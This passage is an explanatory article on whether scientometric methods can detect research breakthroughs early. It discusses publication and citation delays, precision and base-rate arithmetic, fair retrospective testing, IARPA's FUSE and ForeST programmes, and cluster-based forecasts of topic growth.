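# Can scientometric methods detect breakthroughs before experts recognize them?

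## What counts as detecting a breakthrough early

Scientometrics is the quantitative study of science through its records, chiefly papers, citations and patents. One of its oldest aims is early detection, which means identifying the advances that will redirect later work before much has been written about them. A reliable way to do this would help research funders decide what to support. In *Making Our Own Luck*, Kris Willis, a former official of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes two risks that programme managers face. They can concentrate money on a few priorities and choose badly, or spread it so thinly that the most promising work is underfunded.

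No database labels breakthroughs, so each study picks a proxy, such as a major prize, a very high citation rank or the approval of a drug. That choice determines how rare breakthroughs are and how long they take to show. Related research studies emergence, the rise of a new technical topic from first results to wide use. In *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015) criticised many studies of emergence for not defining it, and proposed five attributes: radical novelty, relatively fast growth, coherence, prominent impact, and uncertainty and ambiguity. Most detection methods measure growth and novelty. Early detection is difficult because the impact is still in the future.

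### The records and their delays

The main data are citations from papers to earlier papers. The simplest link is the direct citation, from a paper to an item in its reference list. *Co‐citation in the scientific literature* (Small, 1973) defined co-citation as the frequency with which two documents are cited together. If forty later papers each cite both A and B, the link between A and B has a strength of forty, even if neither cites the other. An algorithm can then group strongly linked papers into research clusters, which stand in for specialties or topics without manual subject labels. Bibliographic coupling links two papers whose reference lists overlap.

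Bibliographic coupling can link a new paper to others sooner than co-citation can. Coupling uses the paper's reference list, which is complete on the day it appears, whereas a co-citation link forms only when a later paper cites both papers.

All of these records arrive late, and journal review causes the first delay. Alvarez-Ponce, Batz and Ramirez Torres (2026), in *Biomedical and life science articles by female researchers spend longer under review*, measured the time from submission to acceptance for 7.8 million articles in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. The median times ranged from 90 to 118 days, were longer for papers by women, and hardly changed between 2003 and 2024. Accepted papers then wait to be published, and *Reducing publication delay to improve the efficiency and impact of conservation science* reports an average of 186 days from submission to publication in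 conservation journals. Preprints, which authors post before review, remove most of this wait in the fields that use them.

A database then has to index the paper. Sticco (2024), in *MEDLINE Indexing Update*, reports that the lag at the US National Library of Medicine was one to three months before the library automated the work in 2022 and has been one day since. Subject labels for new topics take longer, because a paper can only receive a label that already exists. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, compared five topics with the official medical vocabulary and found that each label appeared between one year and just over seven years after the topic's visible rise.

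Citations are slower still. In the natural and life sciences, they peak on average in the third or fourth year after publication, according to *Dynamic disruption index across citation and cited references windows* (Chen, Bornmann and Bu, 2025). *The Journal Impact Factor* (2018) reports that, over thirty years, papers received 16% of their citations in the first two years in physics, 15% in biomedical research, 8% in the social sciences and 7% in psychology. Downloads come sooner. *Benchmark Datasets for Lead-Lag Forecasting on Social Platforms* (2025) shows that, for papers on the preprint server arXiv, early downloads track five-year citation counts better than early citations do until about the fiftieth day.

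Citation counts from a paper's first few years are noisy, and ranking by them also tilts the list towards work that will fade. *Is scientific literature subject to a sell-by-date?* (2009) grouped papers from 1981 by how their citations aged, and compared each group with the average for its field. After three years, the "flash in the pan" papers scored highest and the papers with delayed recognition scored below average. After twenty years, the delayed papers scored roughly twice the average and the "flash in the pan" papers scored lowest.

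Some measures can't be computed until years after a paper is published. The disruption index, which measures whether later papers cite a work instead of its predecessors, usually needs five years of citations, so a 2017 paper usually can't be scored before 2022. Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026) point out in *Citations Are Late* that a method that reads the text of papers will be years ahead of this index simply because of that delay. They report this lead separately from any lead over the breakthrough itself.

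Patents cover work that companies may never describe in journals, and they cite earlier patents and papers. However, under section 122 of the US patent statute, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Confidential status of applications; publication of patent applications*, the US patent office publishes most applications only 18 months after the earliest filing date the applicant claims. If an inventor files a provisional application in January 2024 and a full one a year later claiming the earlier date, they can expect publication around July 2025. The office does not publish provisional applications, abandoned applications or those under a secrecy order. Applicants can ask for earlier publication, but the office needs about 14 weeks to produce the document.

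### Earlier than whom?

Claims of early detection usually take the form "years before experts". Experts, however, do not recognise an advance all at once.

Specialists are the first to recognize a breakthrough, and they show it by changing what they work on. They drop a project, repeat the new experiment, or put a student on it. Funders and the press notice later, sometimes much later. Willis gives the example of Katalin Karikó, who spent years failing to win grants for the mRNA work that eventually earned her and Drew Weissman a Nobel Prize. Prize committees come last. Scientific American's *Hidden Patterns Show Nobel Prize Science Trends* gives an average of 20 years between the earliest work a Nobel honours and the award. Syukuro Manabe, for example, received the 2021 physics prize for climate modelling done in the 1960s.

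*The Nobel Prize delay* (2014) found that the time between a discovery and its Nobel Prize is growing in all three science fields, fastest in physics. According to the Deccan Herald's report on the study, the share of physics prizes awarded more than 20 years after the discovery rose from about 11% before 1940 to 60% by 1985. The share rose from 15% to 52% in chemistry and from 24% to 45% in medicine.

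It is therefore easy to identify a breakthrough before a prize committee does. A method could flag a discovery four years after it was made, based on its many citations, and still be sixteen years ahead of an average Nobel, even if every specialist in the field was already working on the subject.

Detecting a breakthrough before specialists do is different from detecting it before it wins a prize, because citation signals come from the specialists' own behaviour. Willis describes scientists who "vote with their feet", staking their careers on a new idea by publishing on it and citing it, and attributes the NIH team's signal to this activity. If a biologist reads a striking result in January, spends the year following it up and submits a paper in December, an ordinary review would put publication in the spring, about fifteen months after the decision to pursue the idea. A cluster needs dozens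 of such papers. The claim that a method detects breakthroughs "years before experts" can therefore be true of prize committees but false of scientists in the laboratories, with funders somewhere in between.

Such a signal can still be useful. No specialist reads all of biomedicine, and someone responsible for the whole field might learn from seeing where the specialists are heading. A pattern across hundreds of papers could even appear before any single contributor would call the work a breakthrough. But showing this would require evidence of what the contributors thought at the time, which a prize date doesn't provide.

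Lead time is the interval between a signal and the recognition a study compares it with, so it depends on which recognition the study uses. Willis reports that the same signal appeared an average of five years before the discovery and up to thirty years before the prize. The paper behind the essay, *Prediction of transformative breakthroughs in biomedical research* (Davis, Busse and colleagues, 2025), claims a lead of up to twelve years over the breakthrough itself.

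The detection date also depends on how it is computed. Gracia, whose company Loxyn keeps its own detector secret, dates the rise of the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir to July 2011, twenty-nine months before US regulators approved it. Other methods cut that lead to as little as seven months. In July 2011, PubMed already held eight papers on the molecule, all under its laboratory code name. The researchers who wrote them probably didn't need an alert. In November 2011, the drug company Gilead announced that it was buying the molecule's developer.

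### Precision, recall and the base rate

A detector that flags topics can be right or wrong in two ways, and each needs its own number. Precision is the share of flagged items that turn out to be real. Recall is the share of real items that the detector flagged. Flagging everything gives perfect recall and terrible precision; flagging one safe bet can do the reverse. The F1 score combines them as a harmonic mean:

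F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. With a precision of 1% and a recall of 100%, F1 is about 0.02, while the ordinary average is about 0.5.

The false alarm rate is the share of unimportant items that the detector wrongly flags. It is easy to confuse with precision, the share of flags that are right. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are real breakthroughs, so a false alarm rate of 1% does not mean that 99 flags in 100 are right.

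If 5 of 50,000 research topics will become breakthroughs, the base rate is 0.01%. A detector that catches 80% of the breakthroughs and wrongly flags 1% of the other topics would find 4 breakthroughs and flag about 500 other topics. Only 4 of the roughly 504 flagged topics would be breakthroughs, so its precision would be about 0.8% and its F1 score about 0.016.

In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

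To reach a precision of one half with 4 hits, the detector can raise at most 4 false alarms among 49,995 topics, a rate of about 0.008%. It would have to cut its false alarms by a factor of 125 without losing recall.

Even so, 0.8% is about eighty times the success rate of picking topics at random. The list may be worth using if an official only wants staff to read up on its 504 topics, since it includes 4 of the 5 breakthroughs. But an agency that gave ten million dollars to every topic would spend five billion dollars on the 500 false alarms.

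An easier marker greatly raises precision. Gracia counts a topic as a success if its yearly papers triple within about three years and reach at least 100, which 1.4% of the topics in PubMed do. Using that base rate in the formula raises the same detector's precision from 0.8% to 53%. Two studies that report different precision on different markers may therefore be describing equally good detectors.

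Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is useless when breakthroughs are this rare. A detector that never flags anything classifies 49,995 of 50,000 topics correctly, or 99.99%, while the detector in the example gets 99.0% right.

The same arithmetic explains why testing on equal numbers of successes and failures inflates a detector's score. It makes sense to train on such balanced sets, because with 5 real cases in 50,000, a learning algorithm can score very well by always predicting no. The problem arises when researchers also report results on a balanced set. Here are the results for the detector from the example, unchanged, on two collections of topics.

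| | 500 breakthroughs, 500 others | 5 breakthroughs, 49,995 others |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 1% |
| Hits | 400 | 4 |
| False alarms | 5 | about 500 |
| Precision | 99% | 0.8% |
| F1 score | 0.88 | 0.016 |

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give a milder example of how precision falls when positives are rarer. A classifier with a precision of 0.6 on ten positives and ten negatives falls to 0.33 on five positives and fifteen negatives, although its recall and false alarm rate are unchanged. They advise testing a finished model on data with the same proportion of positives as the real population. They also warn about the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a popular measure of how reliably a model ranks positives above negatives. AUC doesn't change with the proportion of positives, so a model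 with a high AUC can still produce a large number of false alarms.

A model's confidence scores have the same problem. If half the topics in its training set were breakthroughs, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 at that base rate. Multiplying those odds by the example's base odds of 5 to 49,995 gives a real probability of about 0.09%.

### What makes a test on past data fair

Researchers rarely want to wait ten years to find out whether a prediction was right, so most studies test methods retrospectively. They cut off the data at a past date, check what the method would have flagged, and compare that with what happened later. Rotolo and colleagues note that scientometric methods work best in retrospect because documents take time to accumulate. It is therefore easy to design a retrospective test that these methods are bound to pass.

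The first requirement is to use only information that was available at the cut-off date. Deleting later papers is not enough to ensure this. Gracia reports a validation that mistakenly used every topic's history through 2025, so its assessment of a topic from 2021 drew on data showing the later collapse of the COVID-19 literature. When the test was rerun without future data, the revised detector did much worse than the version it was meant to replace. Databases also add new labels to old papers. One medical subject label, created in 2019, is now attached to articles from 2006, so using it to select papers from 2010 brings in knowledge from nine years later. Language models trained on recent text can also bring in later knowledge. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues used one to read old abstracts, instructing it to use no outside knowledge and to quote its evidence. They say that this limits the leak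 but does not eliminate it.

The outcomes must also be chosen by a rule rather than from memory. Anyone can find a signal before a famous discovery, because in hindsight some curve was always rising. Gracia makes this point about sofosbuvir, writing that a case chosen for its fame "demonstrates nothing". A test should define success in advance, apply that definition to every topic on the list, and fix the list's length, because a list that can grow will eventually include a success.

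A test also needs a rule for failure. Gracia's rule counts a topic as failed if its number of papers per year drops by 30% or more. This happens to 9.4% of topics, about seven times as many as succeed. A test that includes only known breakthroughs can measure recall, but not how many topics that stagnated or failed showed the same signal.

Finally, a method has to beat simple rules. Gracia tested some on PubMed, using each to pick twenty topics for each of six years, 120 picks in all. Random picks from all topics would yield 1.8 successes and 10.3 failures on average. Picking the biggest topics yielded no successes, because topics that large do not triple in size. Picking the topics that had grown fastest recently yielded 22 successes, twelve times better than chance, but also 47 failures. A sophisticated method that finds 20 successes therefore does worse than this simple rule, unless it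 also avoids the failures.

The pool used for random picks matters just as much. Gracia's detector first narrows PubMed to a set of promising candidates, then ranks them. Random picks from that set yield 26.7 successes, compared with 1.8 from all of PubMed. Comparing the ranking with random picks from the larger pool would therefore attribute the gain from narrowing to the ranking.

A team that tries hundreds of methods and publishes the best can also get a high score by luck alone. To measure this effect, Gracia shuffled the verdicts 20,000 times and kept the best-scoring method each time. The highest score from any shuffle was 47 successes out of 120, well above the expected 26.7.

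Even when a test meets all these conditions, its designer knows which topics took off. The only way to avoid this problem completely is to make predictions before the outcomes are known. Gracia has done this with six lists of topics, publishing a digital fingerprint of each to prove that the list existed on a given date without revealing it. Gracia will release the lists for judgment in 2029 and 2030.

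## FUSE, the US intelligence programme to find emerging technologies

In September 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies, began a five-year programme called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE). It aimed to automate early detection across all of science and technology. Computers would scan the world's papers and patents and give intelligence analysts a ranked list of technical areas that were starting to emerge. *IARPA Launches New Program to Enable the Rapid Discovery of Emerging Technical Capabilities* (2011), the announcement by IARPA's parent body, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), quoted programme manager Dewey Murdick as saying that identifying trends "before the capability is fully developed" was critical to keeping an intelligence advantage.

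Analysts did this work by hand at the time. In *FUSE*, a briefing for would-be contractors, Murdick (2010) described assessments that took months, covered one technical area at a time and started from key phrases the analyst already knew. He wanted a system that could assess every technical area in 24 hours and do so again every month. The literature included about 55 million English-language publications, 6 million English-language patents, 8 million Japanese patents and 2 million Chinese patents.

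Murdick said in FedInsider's *Intel Community Operative Builds Electronic Crystal Ball* that an expert in a narrow domain can scan its literature and have a good idea of what is coming. An analyst who watches for anything that might affect national security doesn't know which literature to read. FUSE therefore had to detect emerging technologies before analysts did, which is much easier than detecting them before the scientists doing the work.

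IARPA gave contracts to four teams, led by the defence company BAE Systems, Columbia University, Raytheon BBN Technologies and the research institute SRI International. According to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Scientists Utilizing New Funding To Develop Computers That Help Search Out the New Technologies* (2012), the BAE team also included Rensselaer, Brandeis University, New York University and 1790 Analytics, a patent analysis firm.

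### From documents to a ranked queue

The programme's main hypothesis was that emergence leaves visible traces in public papers and patents, according to IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program*. Murdick defined the emergence of a technical capability as everything from discovery or invention through adoption to diffusion. He defined a technical area as a set of at least about a hundred related documents.

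The minimum of a hundred documents limits how early the system can detect a technology. One of Murdick's own examples is the DNA microarray, a chip that measures the activity of many genes at once. Its inventors applied for a patent in June 1989 and published in *Science* in February 1991. The NIH and the Department of Energy gave grants to Affymetrix, the company behind it, in 1992. The first academic papers exploring applications came in 1993. The two agencies had probably recognized the technology before there were a hundred documents for a computer to group.

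The planned system worked in five steps:

1. Software marks up the full text of each document. It labels names, places, dates and funding sources, and classifies sentences as background, method, result and so on.
2. The system combines these marks across related documents to produce features, such as the concepts and organisations that distinguish one group of papers from another.
3. It follows each feature over time and looks for landmarks, such as an inflection point, a maximum or a plateau. A library of known landmark sequences helps it recognize patterns.
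4. Statistical models convert the patterns into indicator scores. The indicators address whether there is a new capability, whether it is maturing, and whether people are applying it.
5. The system ranks technical areas by their scores and puts them in a queue for analysts.

Murdick's other worked example is the genetic algorithm, a computing technique that searches for solutions by imitating mutation and selection. Its landmarks include John Holland's 1975 book, the first international conference in 1985, a special double issue of the journal *Machine Learning* in 1988 and a *Scientific American* article in 1992. Specialists produced most of these signals themselves by organising conferences and editing journals. A system that detected the 1985 conference would have been seven years ahead of the *Scientific American* article but ten years behind Holland's book.

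Murdick also wanted analysts to be able to audit the results by tracing a high score back to its evidence. *Explaining Scientific and Technical Emergence Forecasting* (Michaelis, McGuinness and colleagues, 2014) presents software that explains a forecast in readable form and lets the analyst see the evidence behind each indicator.

### How IARPA planned to judge the queue

IARPA planned to supply case studies, written with help from specialists, of technologies that had emerged since 1980 and of others that had not. Murdick told FedInsider that in the early work the teams would take technologies known to have emerged and check whether a model could find the signs in literature from the preceding decades, rather than make predictions. He gave the example of flash memory, which grew out of chip designs that researchers had theorised about in the 1970s and received wide publicity from 1984.

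The later phases were to test the queue itself. To measure precision, experts would judge whether each of the top items in a team's queue was a "High Priority for Review", using a protocol published beforehand. To measure recall, IARPA would check where the system placed a control group of positive and negative cases. Including negative cases is a strength because they can reveal false alarms. IARPA also planned to add irrelevant and error-filled documents to see whether they disrupted the rankings.

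| Phase | Length | Task | Target for top items judged high priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 months | Case studies | None |
| 2a | 15 months | Case studies plus many thousands of technical areas | Over 60% |
| 2b | 15 months | The same | Over 80% |
| 3 | 12 months | Emergence that combines dissimilar technical areas | Over 70% |

The target is lower in the last phase, where the task is harder because the system would have to detect several separate fields combining into one capability.

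These targets are far higher than the 0.8% precision of the example detector in the previous section, but they apply to a much easier marker. Murdick explained "High Priority for Review" as "worth looking at". A tool that gives an analyst fifty items, forty of them worth reading, is useful even if none of the forty becomes a breakthrough. The base rate is also unknown. If experts would call a third of randomly chosen technical areas worth a look, a score of 60% is less than twice as good as chance. Murdick's list of metrics included no comparison with a random queue or with a simple rule such as choosing the fastest-growing areas.

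The expert verdicts don't measure lead time either, because they don't record whether the expert already knew that the item mattered.

### ARBITER, the BAE Systems forecaster

*Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents*, by Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues on the BAE team, is the most detailed published account of a FUSE system. It describes ARBITER, which processes papers and patents in English and Chinese. The published test covers only patents, and it forecasts the use of individual terms, such as "RFID antenna", instead of whole technical areas. The team explains that it could not train a model on groups of terms because it had no good way to establish which groups had truly emerged.

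ARBITER treats a technology as a network that connects people, organisations, documents and terms, and defines emergence as the strengthening of that network. It has more than 200 indicators. Many record how often inventors and companies use a term each year, or whether the term appears in a patent's legal claims. Others analyse the wording of documents. ARBITER judges a technology's maturity, for example, by counting phrases in which authors report having used it for some purpose. It identifies components by looking for sentences in which a larger device "contains" the technology. Further indicators measure citations and the track records of inventors.

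Most indicators produce one number per year. ARBITER reduces each series to a single value, using its slope, its average growth rate or its total over three years. A Bayesian network then combines 30 to 50 of the indicators. The network begins with a probability for each possible level of future use and updates those probabilities using the value of each indicator. ARBITER's networks include links between indicators because some of them, such as the number of inventors and the number of patents, largely repeat each other and so are not independent evidence.

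To test the system, the team gave it documents up to a chosen year and compared its forecasts with the use of each term three years later. The figures are averages over several technology areas, including computer science and biotechnology. For English patents, Babko-Malaya and colleagues report an "average recall of 0.49 and 0.52", where the second number is probably meant to be precision.

| Patents | Recall | Precision | F1 score | False alarms per 100 flagged terms |
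|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.49 | 0.52 (probably) | 0.50 | 48 |
| Chinese | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 39 |

ARBITER therefore missed about half of the terms that rose, and two-fifths to half of its flags were wrong. Babko-Malaya and colleagues think precision was higher for Chinese patents because a larger share of the Chinese terms were rising anyway. This is the base rate effect from the previous section, so the Chinese model was not necessarily the better detector.

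They don't report the base rates, so it is hard to say how good the English result is. If 10% of the English terms rose, a precision of 0.52 is about five times better than chance and implies a false alarm rate of 5%. If 30% rose, it is less than twice as good as chance and implies a false alarm rate of about 19%. Even at the 5% false alarm rate, with the same recall and the earlier example's base rate of 5 breakthroughs in 50,000 topics, only about one flag in a thousand would be right.

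The team's tuning method may also have inflated the model's measured performance. An automated search tried many combinations of indicators and settings and kept those with good recall and precision. The search also varied how much a term had to increase to count as truly rising, and Babko-Malaya and colleagues don't state the final threshold. They describe cross-validation, in which a model is repeatedly scored on terms left out of its training, but they don't mention a final set of terms excluded from the search.

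#### Past growth predicts future growth

The team also used rank correlation to test each indicator separately on English computer science patents. This measure is 1 if an indicator ranks terms in exactly the order of their later growth, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Indicators of past momentum did best. The slope of a term's yearly use had a correlation of 0.50, and the best momentum indicator reached 0.52.

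Most of the other indicators added little once the team controlled for past use. The best was a count of statements that a technology was useful or in use, with a correlation of 0.20. Another indicator measured how often a term appeared in "emerging clusters" of patents, which the section on patents explains. Its correlation was up to 0.42 by itself but fell to −0.06 after the control for past use. The team notes that its models kept selecting indicators based on documents and inventors, which suggests that these still helped in combination. However, the team doesn't report the recall and precision of a model that used only past growth, so the benefit of the other indicators is unclear.

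Signs of practical use also predicted growth better than signs of debate. This is a problem for early detection, because the best signals came from technologies that people were already using. Babko-Malaya and colleagues suggest that scientists contrast new ideas with existing work early on, and do so less as the ideas gain acceptance, but counts of such contrasts had a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.26 with growth.

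ARBITER was also much better at predicting whether use of a term would rise than how much it would rise. The slope of yearly use had a correlation of 0.53 with whether use rose, but only 0.22 with the size of the increase among terms that did rise. Finding breakthroughs requires predicting the size, because many terms rise a little.

In ten example forecasts from 2007 to 2010, ARBITER gave its highest scores to "RFID antenna" (0.60) and "instant messaging" (0.47). It forecast modest growth for "cellular telephone", "GPS", "XML" and "Linux operating system", which were already well known in 2007. The combined forecast for "quantum computing" was zero, the lowest of the ten, because the term had rarely appeared in patents by then. Yet quantum computing scored highest of the ten on another indicator, the number of inventors who described the technology as an invention. Babko-Malaya and colleagues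 suggest that such an indicator could help identify newer technologies.

Rising use of a term is also a weak marker of a breakthrough because technologies change names, as sofosbuvir did. The appearance of a new name can look like a sudden rise, and an old name can fall out of use while the technology is still doing well.

### Columbia's forecasts of scientific terms

Columbia University's team worked on scientific papers. The team's *DETAiLS* describes a system that forecasts the impact of terms, authors and papers. *Predicting the Impact of Scientific Concepts Using Full-Text Features* (McKeown, Daume and colleagues, 2016) reports the main test and explains how FUSE defined success for a term.

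The programme counted how many papers in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* contained the term. Let r be a weighted average of the yearly count up to the date of the forecast, and f the same average up to the target year, with recent years counting for more. The score is then:

score = (1 − r/f) × (1 − 1/f)

The score is zero if f is below 1 or below r. The first factor rewards relative growth, and the second reduces the score of terms that remain rare. A term that goes from 5 papers to 20 scores 0.71, while one that goes from 1 to 4 scores 0.56, although both quadrupled. Using relative growth keeps biology, which publishes far more than pure mathematics, from dominating the results.

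By this definition, a term succeeds when it appears more often in three highly selective journals. This is a form of recognition by editors and reviewers that often comes well after specialists have taken up an idea.

McKeown and colleagues used 2003 as the starting point and forecast scores for 5,923 terms in each year from 2004 to 2007. They had the full text of 3.8 million articles from the publisher Elsevier and 48 million records from Web of Science, a citation database. Their software classified sentences by purpose, such as stating an aim or contrasting earlier work, and judged whether each citation was positive or negative. It also mapped who wrote with whom and who cited whom. For 2007, the best system's forecasts had a correlation of 0.39 with the real scores, which means they accounted for about 15% of the variation between terms. The rank correlation was 0.43.

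The system correctly forecast that "microRNA", the term for a class of small molecules that regulate genes, would become prominent and that "rewiring" would not. The actual score for "microRNA" rose from 0.55 in 2004 to 0.91 in 2007.

The team mainly wanted to know whether full articles were worth analysing. On the Elsevier articles alone, text features had a rank correlation of 0.37, compared with 0.19 for metadata such as authors, journals and citations. When the metadata covered all 48 million records, the gap narrowed considerably, with text at 0.41 and metadata at 0.34. In a test of separate indicators for 2006, tracking the number of papers, authors, institutions and journals involved with a term gave a correlation of 0.29, almost as high as the best text indicator's 0.30. Citation sentiment had a correlation of only 0.07.

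The test also used information from after 2003. The terms came from papers that the three journals published between 1991 and 2007, and the team removed rare terms because those could not emerge within the data. A forecaster in 2003 would have had to consider those rare terms too, and would not have known which new ones were about to appear in *Nature*. The model also learned from other terms' scores in 2007. The test shows that terms which grew had features in common, but a forecaster in 2003 would have had to learn those features from an earlier period, without knowing whether they still applied.

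### What became of the targets

IARPA doesn't appear to have published the share of queue items that experts judged worth reviewing, or said whether FUSE met its targets of 60%, 80% and 70%. Comparable results for the SRI and Raytheon BBN systems don't appear to be public either. The correlations and recall figures from Columbia and BAE can't replace these results, because they measure the growth of terms instead of expert verdicts on a queue. The next section covers later forecasts of research topics, which researchers have compared with FUSE benchmarks.

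IARPA narrowed the programme's aims. According to the original programme page, FUSE would produce groups of documents that represent an emerging area, in English and at least two other languages. On a later page, IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE)*, the planned output is technical terms in English and Chinese. The later page also lists only three lead contractors, omitting BAE Systems without explanation. A ranked list of terms is easier to produce and score than groups of documents, but an analyst has to work out which area each term belongs to.

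IARPA also asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, to find out what government users wanted. *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government* (Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta, 2016) reports interviews with staff at eleven agencies and offices. Only one used automated forecasting, and it forecast energy supply and demand rather than technology. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research had commissioned an evaluation of FUSE for its own programme managers. The paper cites a related report as forthcoming, but its findings don't appear to be public.

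The interviews suggest that even a successful FUSE would have had trouble finding customers. It predicted which terms would be used more in the next two to three years, but agencies that fund research wanted forecasts for the next 5 to 20. Many interviewees cared more about keeping up with new work than about predicting the future, and wanted tools to track and summarise it. Several distrusted automated tools of any kind. At the Air Force office, interviewees said that "the burden of proof is so much higher on machines". One reason is accountability, since a manager can question an expert whose forecast fails but can't question a model.

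Users at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction, said they would accept any certainty above 50% if the results were transparent and analytically sound. ARBITER's precision was about 50% when it predicted which patent terms would rise over three years, but the agency wanted warnings of threats 5 to 15 years ahead.

### ForeST and SciCast: asking people instead

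While FUSE was running, IARPA also tried getting forecasts directly from scientists. Its Forecasting Science and Technology programme (ForeST) ran from June 2013 to June 2015, with George Mason University, SRI International and BAE Systems as lead contractors. Its main project was SciCast, a public forecasting tournament run by George Mason.

SciCast was a prediction market, in which participants trade on the probability of an event and the market price serves as the forecast. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* explains that averaging many people's opinions cancels out individual biases but dilutes the views of the best-informed, whereas a market gives more influence to people who have been accurate in the past. Participants could change their forecasts at any time, and the market was combinatorial, meaning they could also forecast one event on the condition that another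 happened.

Some questions were about research, such as when someone would demonstrate a working graphene nano-antenna. Others were about products, such as the price of the consumer version of Google Glass. The questions had definite answers, and IARPA scored the forecasts as events occurred. This was a stronger test than most in FUSE, because the forecasters could not have known the outcome.

IARPA reports that SciCast attracted more than 10,000 participants and over 700 questions, and that independent testing found it beat accuracy benchmarks by "up to 40%". It describes the benchmarks only as alternative forecasting methods used in academia, industry and the intelligence agencies, without naming them. It also doesn't explain how accuracy was measured or give the average gain, which could be much smaller than 40%.

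A market of scientists can show officials what specialists believe before citations build up, but it only covers questions that somebody has thought to ask. IARPA tried to combine the two approaches. According to IARPA's *ForeST*, the programme built directly on FUSE and sought ways for computers to generate forecasting questions from signals in papers and patents. Scientists would then judge how likely each outcome was.

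## Forecasting which research topics will grow

ARBITER and Columbia's system forecast single terms. After managing FUSE, Murdick worked with two specialists in mapping scientific literature to forecast whole topics. *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) divided the world's papers into about 100,000 research clusters and forecast which would grow exceptionally over the next three years. It compared more than a million forecasts with the outcomes.

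### Grouping papers into clusters

The team linked papers in Elsevier's Scopus database by direct citation, because co-citation or bibliographic coupling would have produced hundreds of billions of links, too many to process. An algorithm then divided the network into groups whose papers cite each other much more than they cite papers outside the group.

They did this twice. For the older model, they formed 91,726 clusters from papers published between 1996 and 2012, then assigned each later paper to the cluster it cited most. The clusters average about 420 papers. For the newer model, they formed 104,677 clusters in 2019 from all papers up to that year.

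Only the older model allows a fair test on past data, because its forecasts from 2013 and 2014 rest on clusters that existed by 2012. In the newer model, a 2010 paper's cluster depends partly on papers that cited it years later, so a "forecast" from 2014 uses some information from after that year. However, the older model cannot form new clusters after 2012, so a topic that began in 2013 can appear only as part of an older cluster.

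### What counts as exceptional growth

Klavans and colleagues measure a cluster's share of all the papers published in a year, much as a company measures its market share. They compare the share in the target year, three years after the forecast, with the share in the cluster's peak year up to the forecast:

yearly growth = (share in target year / share in peak year)^(1 / years between them)

Growth is exceptional if the result exceeds 1.08, or 8% a year. Because growth is measured from the peak, a cluster recovering from a slump must first return to that peak. The threshold comes from business portfolio analysis, which treats 10% growth as the line between strong and weak markets. The total number of papers grows by about 2% a year, so 8% growth in a cluster's share is about 10% growth in its papers.

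Under this standard, a cluster that peaks at 100 papers in the forecast year needs only about 134 papers three years later, whereas Gracia's rule requires a topic to triple.

The main results cover only clusters with at least 20 papers in the forecast year, because users don't care about smaller ones and tiny clusters are noisy. Growing from five papers to seven, for example, would count as exceptional. About 3.8% of the clusters that met this minimum in 2014 went on to grow exceptionally.

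### The score

The team tested ten indicators and kept four:

- **Stage** is 1 / (years since the peak + 1), so it is highest for a cluster that is at its peak now.
- **Paper vitality** is the average of 1 / (age + 1) over the cluster's papers from the last ten years. It is high when most of the papers are new.
- **Change in reference vitality** compares the age of the work that the cluster cites now with its own ten-year norm. It is meant to detect an old topic that has started to build on a recent discovery.
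- **Top-journal papers** is the number of papers in the 250 highest-ranked journals.

Each indicator is expressed as the number of standard deviations from that year's average. Then:

score = 0.292 × stage + 0.473 × paper vitality + 0.100 × change in reference vitality + 0.113 × top-journal papers

In 2014, the computing cluster on software-defined networks had values of 3.47, 5.03, 0.54 and 3.12, which give a score of 3.80, the highest in its field. Its share of papers then grew by 45.9% a year.

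Stage and paper vitality contribute most to the score, and both measure whether a topic is young and still rising. Of the clusters that were at their peak in 2013, 18% went on to grow exceptionally, compared with 7% of those one year past their peak and 4 of the 13,150 that were more than five years past it. The score therefore mainly measures momentum, as ARBITER's best indicators do, and will almost never flag a dormant topic that is about to revive.

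### Hits, misses and false alarms

Klavans and colleagues judge their forecasts by the critical success index, a measure that weather forecasters use for storms:

critical success index = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)

The critical success index excludes the thousands of clusters that the method correctly doesn't flag, so it isn't inflated when growth is rare, as accuracy is. The benchmark is 25%, the score of a forecaster who warns of major storms three days ahead, is right about one time in three and misses about half of the storms. For 100 storms, that means 50 hits, 100 false alarms and 50 misses, so the score is 50/200.

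The paper calls this the FUSE benchmark, but it is much less demanding than IARPA's original precision targets of 60% to 80%. The team reports that defining success was FUSE's main difficulty, and that the storm comparison came from talks with potential users.

The paper gives precision and recall by field for the 2014 forecasts. The counts below follow from those percentages.

| Field | Clusters that grew | Flagged | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Success index |
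|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied physics | 139 | 207 | 95 | 112 | 44 | 38% |
| Computing | 172 | 259 | 111 | 148 | 61 | 35% |
| Biochemistry | 98 | 145 | 61 | 84 | 37 | 34% |
| Medicine | 113 | 164 | 58 | 106 | 55 | 26% |
| Basic physics | 10 | 14 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 26% |
| Engineering | 163 | 242 | 82 | 160 | 81 | 25% |
| Sustainability | 134 | 199 | 61 | 138 | 73 | 22% |
| Infectious disease | 21 | 29 | 9 | 20 | 12 | 22% |
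| Civics (law, economics, politics) | 155 | about 233 | 46 | about 187 | 109 | 13% |
| All fields | 1,005 | about 1,492 | 528 | about 964 | 477 | 27% |

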